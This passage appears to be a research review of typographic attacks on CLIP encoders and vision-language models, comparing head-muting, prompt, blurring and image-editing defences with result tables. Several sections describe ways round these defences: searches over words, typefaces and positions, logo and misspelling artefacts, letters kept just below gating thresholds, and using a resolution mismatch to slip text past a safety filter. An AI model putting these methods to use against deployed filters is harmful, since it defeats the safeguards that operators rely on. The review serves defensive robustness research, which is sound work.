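The small vocabulary of that set may be part of the reason. It has eight written words, each in about 20 photographs, so the model can lose more than ten points if the remaining heads still carry just one of those words to the class token. In RTA-100, which has 100 words, a single word affects a much smaller share of the photographs. Counting the errors separately for each word would test this explanation.

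In the reruns, Defense-Prefix's gain on Disentangling shrank from 32 points in ViT-B/16 to less than 2 in each of the two largest models. Its token changes only the text vector, and in those models that change is evidently too small to offset the written word's effect on the image vector.

An engineer can use Defense-Prefix together with head or latent suppression, because Defense-Prefix changes the text side and suppression changes the image side. Joseph and colleagues tried this combination on ViT-B/32 with their 495 suppressed latents.

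| Repair | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Suppressed latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Combining the two repairs adds five points on Disentangling and nothing on the other two sets. The repairs seem to correct mostly the same errors on RTA-100, where more than a quarter of the pictures still fool the model.

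### Blurring the text first

A much simpler defence removes the text before the encoder processes the picture. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector, PaddleOCR, on every picture and blurred only the regions it detected. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100 with text.

| Model | No repair | Dyslexify | Blurring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
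| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| ViT-g | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 80.5 |

Blurring beats Dyslexify by 2 to 11 points at every size. It changes clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points, and removing heads as well brings no further benefit. A repair that only has to raise accuracy on pictures like these doesn't require knowledge of the encoder's heads.

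Hufe and colleagues reply that text detection takes extra time on every picture, while removing heads is a one-time step that doesn't slow the model down. The extra time matters to a company that encodes billions of pictures, but probably not to a clinic that checks a few hundred skin photographs a day. They don't report how long detection takes, so readers can't work out from their paper how many pictures it would take for the delay to matter.

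They also point out that we learn nothing from blurring about why the model fails. This is a good reason to study the heads, but it doesn't make the repaired model safer. Understanding the failure would be a practical advantage if it led to protection that blurring can't give, such as resistance to text that a detector misses.

The test may have favoured blurring, because the added words were in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial, which a text detector should find easily. Hufe and colleagues report no blurring results for the handwritten notes in RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT. Liu and colleagues' neon signs and engraved plates would be a harder test for a detector, but their comparison doesn't include blurring.

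### Lost reading ability

Muting text-reading heads should make an encoder worse at reading, and Hufe and colleagues measured by how much. They used IIIT5K, a set of pictures that each show a word, and had the model choose the right word from a list. The table compares the model's accuracy when the list is short to the gain on ImageNet-100 with text.

| Model | Reading before | Reading after | Loss (points) | Gain under attack (points) |
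|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 30.5 | 19.9 |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 30.3 | 20.3 |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 12.2 | 21.3 |
| ViT-g | 65.1% | 51.4% | 13.7 | 22.1 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 20.4 | 16.7 |

With a longer list, the losses range from about 9 to 20 points. Hufe and colleagues conclude that the repaired models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading, such as finding a shop by its sign.

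A model that gains more protection doesn't necessarily lose more reading ability. ViT-H and ViT-g lose less than half as much reading ability as ViT-B and gain slightly more protection against attacks. Some heads may matter for recognising a word that fills the picture but not for an attack, where the word competes with an object. If so, a search for heads that also measured reading could find a repair that reduces reading ability less.

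Liu and colleagues leave to future work how their repairs affect the model's ability to read text, so it is unclear whether the repairs' higher accuracy under attack comes with a greater loss of that ability. With Defense-Prefix, a user who wants to search for written words can omit the token. Blurring removes whatever text the detector finds, but the user can still send the original picture to the same encoder.

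### Labels, computing time and clean accuracy

The next table lists times and changes in clean accuracy. The times are for ViT-H on one GPU, which is an H200 for the first two rows and an A100 for the fourth. The accuracy changes are averages over the five model sizes.

| Repair | Labels needed | Time to set up | Clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | Objects | 11 hours | −0.1 |
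| Dyslexify | Objects | 6.7 hours | −0.3 |
| Clarity Score | None | Not given | −1.0 |
| Text Attribution Score, random directions | None at the default threshold | 24 seconds | −0.5 |
| Blurring | None | None, but detection for every picture | −0.1 |

Random directions have a clear advantage in set-up time, which lets an engineer repeat the search for every new encoder.

Liu and colleagues estimate that Dyslexify needs one pass through the encoder for every head and every training picture. For ViT-B, that would be 144 passes per picture, compared with six forward and six backward passes for the version of Defense-Prefix that Hufe and colleagues trained. Yet when Hufe and colleagues timed both methods on ViT-B, Dyslexify took about one hour and Defense-Prefix about four. The estimate is a worst case, because the search stops after ten unhelpful heads in a row and so never tests most heads.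 On ViT-L, the two methods took about the same time.

Memory can limit these repairs more than time does. Dyslexify runs on a 24-gigabyte graphics card even for the largest model, whereas Defense-Prefix ran out of memory on models larger than ViT-L because its training passes gradients through the network.

The Clarity Score's average loss of one point comes mostly from ViT-bigG/14. Defense-Prefix has the smallest average loss on ImageNet-100, but it was trained on pictures of those classes. On aircraft types, which it wasn't trained on, Hufe and colleagues found that it lost 3.4 points with a ViT-L, twice as much as Dyslexify.

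### The missing comparison with adversarial training

None of these comparisons includes TeCoA, FARE or another encoder trained to resist small perturbations. Liu et al., Hufe et al. and Joseph et al. also don't test their repaired encoders against such perturbations. These studies therefore don't make the central comparison, which is between removing parts of an encoder that people can interpret and training it on attacks without identifying such parts.

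Researchers could compare the repairs using four versions of one encoder: unmodified, with text-reading heads muted, adversarially fine-tuned, and with both changes. They would test each version on photographs with misleading words, PGD attacks and clean pictures. The PGD attacks would have to target each version separately, since a perturbation made for the unmodified encoder might fail on another version only because it doesn't transfer.

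Muting attention heads will probably do little against PGD, because the attacker can compute gradients through the remaining heads, but it might weaken universal perturbations that contain lettering. Adversarial fine-tuning probably won't help much against words added to an image, because they change pixels by far more than the limit used in training.

All four versions need the same starting weights, because training data alone can change vulnerability more than a repair does. Westerhoff and colleagues showed this with SCAM, a set of 1,162 phone photographs taken by nine people. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and the encoder has to choose between the object's name and the written word. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words. For comparison, the researchers made copies with the writing painted over. The words lowered the accuracy of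 99 encoders by an average of 26 percentage points.

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 40.1% on these photographs, while a model of the same design trained on different data scored 74.7%. TeCoA and FARE start from OpenAI's weights, but the head repairs by Liu, Hufe and their colleagues start from OpenCLIP's. Comparing the repaired encoders directly would therefore mix the effects of repair with those of training data.

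Westerhoff and colleagues also compared versions of ViT-B/16 that differ in their training data.

| Training data for ViT-B/16 | Accuracy on SCAM |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, filtered by caption text | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP similarity | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |

The low score after filtering by CLIP similarity makes sense, because this filter favours pictures whose visible text matches their captions. A different filter might therefore prevent more errors than a later repair corrects. However, the first two models may also be worse at recognising objects in general, which a test with only two possible answers would hardly show.

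*Less is More* (2023) extends the idea of cleaner data by training CLIP on images whose text regions have been filtered out or blurred. Adding such a model to the comparison would show how much an encoder gains from learning to read text less well during training.

Liu and colleagues' table also omits retraining specifically against written words. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* reports gains of up to 19.6 points over the best of PAINT, Defense-Prefix and the learned projection. This is larger than any average gap between Defense-Prefix and the head selections, so a direct test could change the ranking. However, the 19.6 points are a maximum rather than an average, and the paper took its figures for the older methods from Azuma and Matsui.

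### Attacks designed for the repaired model

All the results so far use attacks prepared without knowledge of the repair, rather than adaptive attacks designed to defeat it. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed why this isn't enough by breaking thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Hufe and colleagues cite that work, but rule out adaptive attacks here because typographic attacks are not differentiable.

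But an attacker can also search by trial and error, and three kinds of evidence suggest that such a search would find weaknesses.

Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the handwriting in their photographs with the same word in a standard typeface, and the attack worked more often. The handwritten word fooled the model on about 31% of the photographs and the printed word on 43%, averaged over encoders that did well on the clean copies. Only the printed word worked on 154 photographs, and only the handwritten word worked on 18. An attacker who could try both would succeed on 44%.

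The choice of written word also affects whether a repair succeeds. Suppose a repair reduces the shift caused by the word written on the cat photograph from 0.07 to 0.02. "Goose", which starts 0.03 behind "cat", would no longer overtake it, but a label that starts only 0.01 behind, perhaps "lynx", still would. Most test sets miss this case because they pair objects with random or unrelated words. *Less is More* uses a harder test, which prints on each ImageNet picture the name of the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confuses with the true one.

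Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) found in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* that an added word or logo was most effective along the top edge of a picture, especially in the middle of that edge.

An attacker choosing among 50 words, 5 typefaces and 9 positions has only 2,250 versions of each photograph to search. The attacker can cut that to 275 by trying each word once and then testing the five best words in all 45 combinations of typeface and position. A graphics card can encode 275 pictures within a minute.

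Gradients are also more useful here than Hufe and colleagues suggest. The choice of word is discrete, but the colour, size and transparency of the letters vary continuously, and muting heads doesn't stop gradients from passing through the rest of the network. They also warn that attackers could craft inputs that draw more attention from the text-reading heads. An attacker who can do that can also look for inputs that avoid those heads.

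Liu and colleagues are more cautious and call their repair "a static defense against a static attack family". They list distorted writing, very faint writing, and attacks through heads with middling scores, which their selection leaves on, as plausible ways around it. Against the version that mutes a head only when its output is unusually large, an attacker could also make the letters just faint enough to keep every selected head below its threshold, then check whether the word still changes the answer.

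Researchers could report the accuracy of the repaired and unmodified encoders after 1, 10 and 100 attack attempts per photograph. If the repaired encoder's advantage disappeared after 100 attempts, the repair would protect only against attackers who make fewer attempts. Researchers should test blurring the same way, because an attacker can also search for lettering that the detector misses.

### Logos and near-miss words

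Qraitem and colleagues carried out a search of this kind on undefended models and extended it beyond class names. They looked for "artifacts", meaning logos and pieces of text that make a model choose a target class. Their search has three stages:

1. Retrieve candidates from a web dataset with prompts such as "a photo of a graphic", and discard any text that exactly matches a class name.
2. Paste each candidate at a random place on pictures of other classes, and record the share of pictures that the model then assigns to the target class.
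3. Try the best candidates in several positions and keep the most effective one.

The second stage needs as few as ten pictures per class, and the attacker only has to query the model. With 1,000 candidates, 100 pictures and 9 positions, a full search would take 900,000 queries. Leaving the positions until last reduces this to 118,000, of which 100,000 are for the second stage and 18,000 are for testing the best 20 candidates in each position.

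The search found the misspelling "senors" for the class "senior", and "J^P^N" and red-and-white designs for "Japan". Brown logos made models answer "brown hair". Combinations of artefacts reached success rates of up to 100%, and artefacts found on one model kept up to 90% of their effect on another. The examples involve age, hair colour and country, where the classes look alike, so success rates might be lower for objects such as cats and geese, which look less alike.

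Qraitem and colleagues tested a defence that mentions the artefact in the prompt, using a captioning model to describe logos. It lowered attack success rates by up to 15%, so most of the strongest attacks still worked.

Muting text-reading heads might stop attacks that use the misspelled words, because those heads respond to the look of script. Muting them is much less likely to stop an attack that uses a brown logo without writing, and a text detector would not remove the logo either. To defend against the logo, an engineer would have to find the parts of the encoder that link it to hair colour, and those parts probably also help the model recognise brown hair.

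## Using a repaired encoder inside a vision-language model

Many image encoders now work inside a vision-language model (VLM), where they encode images for a language model. Researchers designed the head repairs for an encoder that compares one image vector with a list of class names, but the repairs lose most of their benefit in a VLM.

### What the language model receives

Muting a head's contribution to the class token can keep "goose" out of CLIP's answer even though the patches under the lettering still contain the word. But most VLMs convert all the patch tokens, including those that cover the letters, into input for the language model, so the language model can still read the word.

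Liu and colleagues therefore used a stronger intervention for VLMs, setting a selected head's output to zero for every token. This stops the head from spreading the word to other patches. It probably can't erase the word from the patches that contain it, because those tokens start with the letters' pixels and pass through many layers before reaching the zeroed heads.

Choosing the heads is also harder, because the attribution score measures what flows into the class token and many VLM encoders have no class token. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* instead uses the first visual token, which belongs to the top-left corner of the picture. Vision transformers are known to store information about the whole picture in patches with little content of their own, and the paper assumes that the corner patch is one of them. In the November paper,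 Liu and colleagues trained new transcoders on each VLM's encoder and scored the heads on pictures with added text.

### Gains of one or two points

Both papers test the repair on RIO-Bench. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, which uses photographs that already contain writing. In the object questions, the model must choose which of four objects is in the picture. The attack prints one of the three wrong options on the photograph, away from any existing text. The printed word names an object closely related to the true one on the hard split, and a less closely related one on the medium and easy splits. Each split has 3,166 questions.

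The table first gives the percentage of correct answers without the repair, with the attacked figure averaged over the three splits. The other columns give the change in percentage points after Liu and colleagues removed the selected heads.

| Model | Clean, no repair | Attacked, no repair | Change: clean | Change: easy | Change: medium | Change: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7 | 44.4 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
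| Gemma 3 12B | 94.6 | 48.2 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9 | 70.0 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 83.7 | 65.0 | +0.4 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 92.0 | 46.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3 | 58.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 92.0 | 53.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The repair raises Gemma's and Qwen's scores under attack by 1.1 to 2.4 points but does not improve InternVL's. In Gemma 3 12B, the added words lower the score by 45 to 49 points, and the repair recovers only 2 to 5% of that loss. The same kind of repair recovered about three quarters of the loss when CLIP classified ImageNet-100 pictures with added text.

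The July paper's abstract reports "substantial gains" on RIO-Bench, but the average gains in its results are 0.0 to 1.7 points. In November, the same six researchers withdrew any claim that their choice of heads beats other choices in VLMs and called the margins modest, which fits both sets of results.

### Random heads do almost as well

The researchers became more cautious after running a control on Gemma 3 12B. They removed the same number of heads from each layer as in the chosen set, but picked them at random. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 3,166.

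| Split | No repair | Chosen heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,000 | 2,996 | 2,986 |
| Easy | 1,605 | 1,636 | 1,641 |
| Medium | 1,539 | 1,572 | 1,571 |
| Hard | 1,477 | 1,485 | 1,457 |

On the easy and medium splits, removing the random heads worked as well as removing the chosen ones. On the hard split, removing the chosen heads gave 28 more correct answers than removing the random ones. Only 8 of those were a gain over the unmodified model, and the other 20 arose because removing the random heads made the model worse.

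Liu and colleagues drew only one random set on Gemma. On CLIP, where they drew twenty per model, the effect on attacked accuracy varied widely between sets, so a second draw on Gemma could give a different result. The results also vary between runs. Removing the chosen heads from Gemma 3 12B gained 2.4 points on the easy split in one run and 1.0 in another.

The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether the small gains were real. It compares the two versions of the model using only the questions that one answered correctly and the other didn't. If the repair made no difference, each version should be right on about half of these questions. With 100 such questions, a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

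On Gemma, always removing the chosen heads gave borderline results on the easy and medium splits (p = 0.06 and 0.05) and no significant gain on the hard split. The gated version, which mutes a head only when it is unusually active, added 104 correct answers over the three attacked splits (p = 0.00008), but its advantage over the ungated version was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The comparison with random heads on the hard split gave p = 0.03, which is weak evidence because any of the three splits could have produced such a result by chance. The test also accounts only for random variation in the questions, not in which random heads were drawn.

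Removing the heads clearly improved Qwen3-VL 8B's results. Always removing them added 185 correct answers, and the gated version added 143 (p below 10⁻¹³). But Liu and colleagues ran no random control on Qwen, so the gain may have little to do with reading text.

### Why InternVL doesn't respond

In InternVL3.5 8B, neither version changed the number of correct answers by more than three on any split, although the gate muted about two of the nine selected heads on a typical picture. Qwen3-VL 8B was more robust than InternVL to begin with and gained the most, so initial robustness can't explain why InternVL changed so little, contrary to what Liu and colleagues suggest.

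Retraining the dictionaries gives a better clue. Gemma's selected heads were the same before and after retraining on two of the four splits and differed by one head on the other two. Qwen's were the same on three splits. In InternVL, the two selections matched completely in the shallowest selected layer, but in the deepest, only a quarter of the heads in either selection were in both. Liu and colleagues conclude that InternVL has no localised text-reading circuit.

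Yet they did find latents in InternVL that respond clearly to lettering, including one that responds to typewriter keys, keyboard keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal. An accurate description of a feature therefore did not guarantee that removing its head would repair the model. The word may reach the language model through the patches under the letters, regardless of what those heads do.

As with CLIP, the dictionaries served only to choose which heads to remove. Removing individual latents instead of whole heads might do less damage and allow a more thorough repair. Pach and colleagues showed in 2025 that SAE latents in CLIP can steer a VLM's output, so researchers could test this.

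Liu and colleagues also used only RIO-Bench's object questions. The benchmark has a reading question for each of the same photographs, and including those questions would have shown how much the repair reduces reading ability.

### The encoder and the language model

A VLM's robustness depends heavily on its language model. Westerhoff and colleagues used their photographs of objects beside handwritten notes to test several versions of LLaVA that share one OpenAI encoder. The encoder alone chose the object over the written word in 34% of the pictures. LLaVA-1.6 chose the object in 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and in 85% with one of 34 billion. The encoder's output must contain enough information about the object to answer correctly, and the larger language model uses that information better.

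In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted written words better when tested alone. They kept the language model and the training the same. The new VLM was not clearly more robust, and its overall performance fell.

Waseda and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained VLMs to handle misleading text. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, training only the language model raised accuracy on object questions under attack from 65.9% to 98.5%, while training only the encoder lowered it to 62.3%. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, training only the encoder helped on object questions but reduced accuracy on ordinary reading questions from 49.5% to 41.7%.

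This is partly because the encoder usually processes the picture without access to the question, so it sends the same tokens whether the user asks about the animal or the sign next to it. Only the language model can use the question to determine whether the writing on the sign matters.

### When to read and when to ignore

A driving system has to read a road sign and also recognise a pedestrian whose shirt has a misleading word on it, so it can't rely on a defence that suppresses all text.

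RIO-Bench tests both abilities on the same photographs. For the reading questions, a language model writes a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" where the sign says "Stop", and a program prints it away from the text needed to answer the question. A model that reads well should therefore score very differently from one that ignores text.

Waseda and colleagues compared three defences. The first is a prompt that makes the model reason about the visual content before it answers. The second trains the model on 16,000 examples, all attacked object questions, which rewards it for ignoring text. The third also trains it on 16,000 examples, but half are attacked object questions and half are attacked reading questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

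| Model and defence | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Reading, clean | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL 7B** | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Reasoning prompt | 96.6 | 76.1 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
| Trained on object questions | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| Trained on both | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| **LLaVA-1.5 13B** | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Reasoning prompt | 94.6 | 78.7 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
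| Trained on object questions | 96.8 | 97.6 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| Trained on both | 97.2 | 97.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 |

Training on object questions alone nearly stops the attack, but LLaVA loses most of its ability to read. For example, the smaller LLaVA trained this way answered "computer monitor" to a reading question about a photograph of an iMac with "dell" added. Training on both object and reading questions gives almost the same protection and preserves nearly all of the reading ability.

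However, the object scores look suspiciously high. After training on both kinds of question, Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.0% on clean pictures and 99.2% on the hard attacks, so the misleading word seems to have helped. The model may have learned that an added word is never the right answer, which rules out the most tempting wrong option on the hard attacks. This rule would fail in a kitchen, where a jar marked "flour" usually contains flour. Printing the true object's name on some test pictures would show whether the models rely on it.

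Another approach is to give the encoder the question, so that what it represents depends on what is asked. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that represents either the object or the writing, depending on a written instruction. Typographic attacks reduced the baseline models' ImageNet accuracy to 48.3%, and instructing the new encoder to ignore the text made it more robust.

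### Editing the text in the picture

*QuISE* (August 2026) presents a defence that needs only a VLM's answers, so it can be used with commercial models whose weights are private. The defence is based on an experiment with 600 attacked pictures and two VLMs. The attack lowered average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Changing how the text in the pictures looked, for instance by blurring or rotating it slightly, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing the text's meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%.

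The defence works as follows:

1. The VLM lists the text in the picture, and separate text-recognition software locates it.
2. The VLM picks out any text that could influence its answer to the question.
3. An editing program makes two copies of the picture, replacing this text with different words that are unrelated to both the question and the picture.
4. The VLM answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree, the defence returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer for the original picture.

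For the cat with "goose" written on it, the replacement words might be "theory" and "policy". If the VLM is asked to name the animal, it should answer "cat" for both copies, so the defence returns that answer. If it is asked to read the label, it should answer "theory" for one copy and "policy" for the other. Because these answers disagree, the defence returns the original answer, "goose", which is correct.

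The table gives the results on 8,558 attacked pictures, in percent. "Recovered" is the share of attack-caused errors that the defence corrected. "Harmed" is the share of correct answers on attacked pictures that the defence made wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Recovered | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 43.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
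| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

InternVL3.5 8B gains 30 points here from editing the picture, though it gained nothing from head removal on RIO-Bench. The attacks differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but editing the picture clearly fixes errors that removing heads did not. Warning the VLM in the prompt about suspicious text recovered only 19 to 29% of the errors and harmed 2 to 13% of the correct answers.

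The low harm rate was measured on attacked pictures, where the added text is meant to mislead. On ordinary reading questions, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80.5% of its original score with the defence. Without the check for agreement, using a single edited copy, it kept only 40.5%. The check can fail if both edits lead to the same wrong answer. For example, if a shop's "open" sign is replaced twice with unrelated words, the VLM might say both times that the shop is closed. Deleting the suspect text instead, which resembles the blurring defence for CLIP, gave 1 to 3 points more accuracy under attack but preserved far less reading ability.

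The defence is also slow. When it edits a picture, it needs at least six calls to the VLM instead of one. It depends on the same VLM to detect the dangerous text, and the paper doesn't test attacks designed to evade this detection.

### How vulnerable current models are

Among the VLMs that Westerhoff and colleagues tested, the large commercial ones resisted handwritten notes best. The notes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 8, but Gemma 3 12B's by 47. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, lost 28 points, while LLaVA-1.6, with 34 billion, lost only 14, so size wasn't the only factor.

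These tests probably understate the danger, because the words on the notes are unrelated to the object and the model chooses between only two answers. In *QuISE*'s tests, GPT-4.1-mini scored 99% on the same photographs, but only 54.8% on a set where a VLM wrote misleading text tailored to each picture. Editing the text raised that score to 76.7%, so the words must have caused a large share of the errors.

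All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, and there seem to be no published results on misleading object labels for the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent related test, in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), covers only reading. It uses 300 pictures, each with two texts in the same place, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. People read both texts correctly in 96% of the pictures. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read most of the outlined texts but at most 1% of the shaded ones, even when told how to look for them.

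When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the pictures from 512 to 64 pixels across, the outlines disappeared, and the models read 94 to 100% of the shaded texts. An attacker could exploit this if a safety filter and the VLM behind it process the same picture at different resolutions, because the filter might approve one text while the VLM reads the other.
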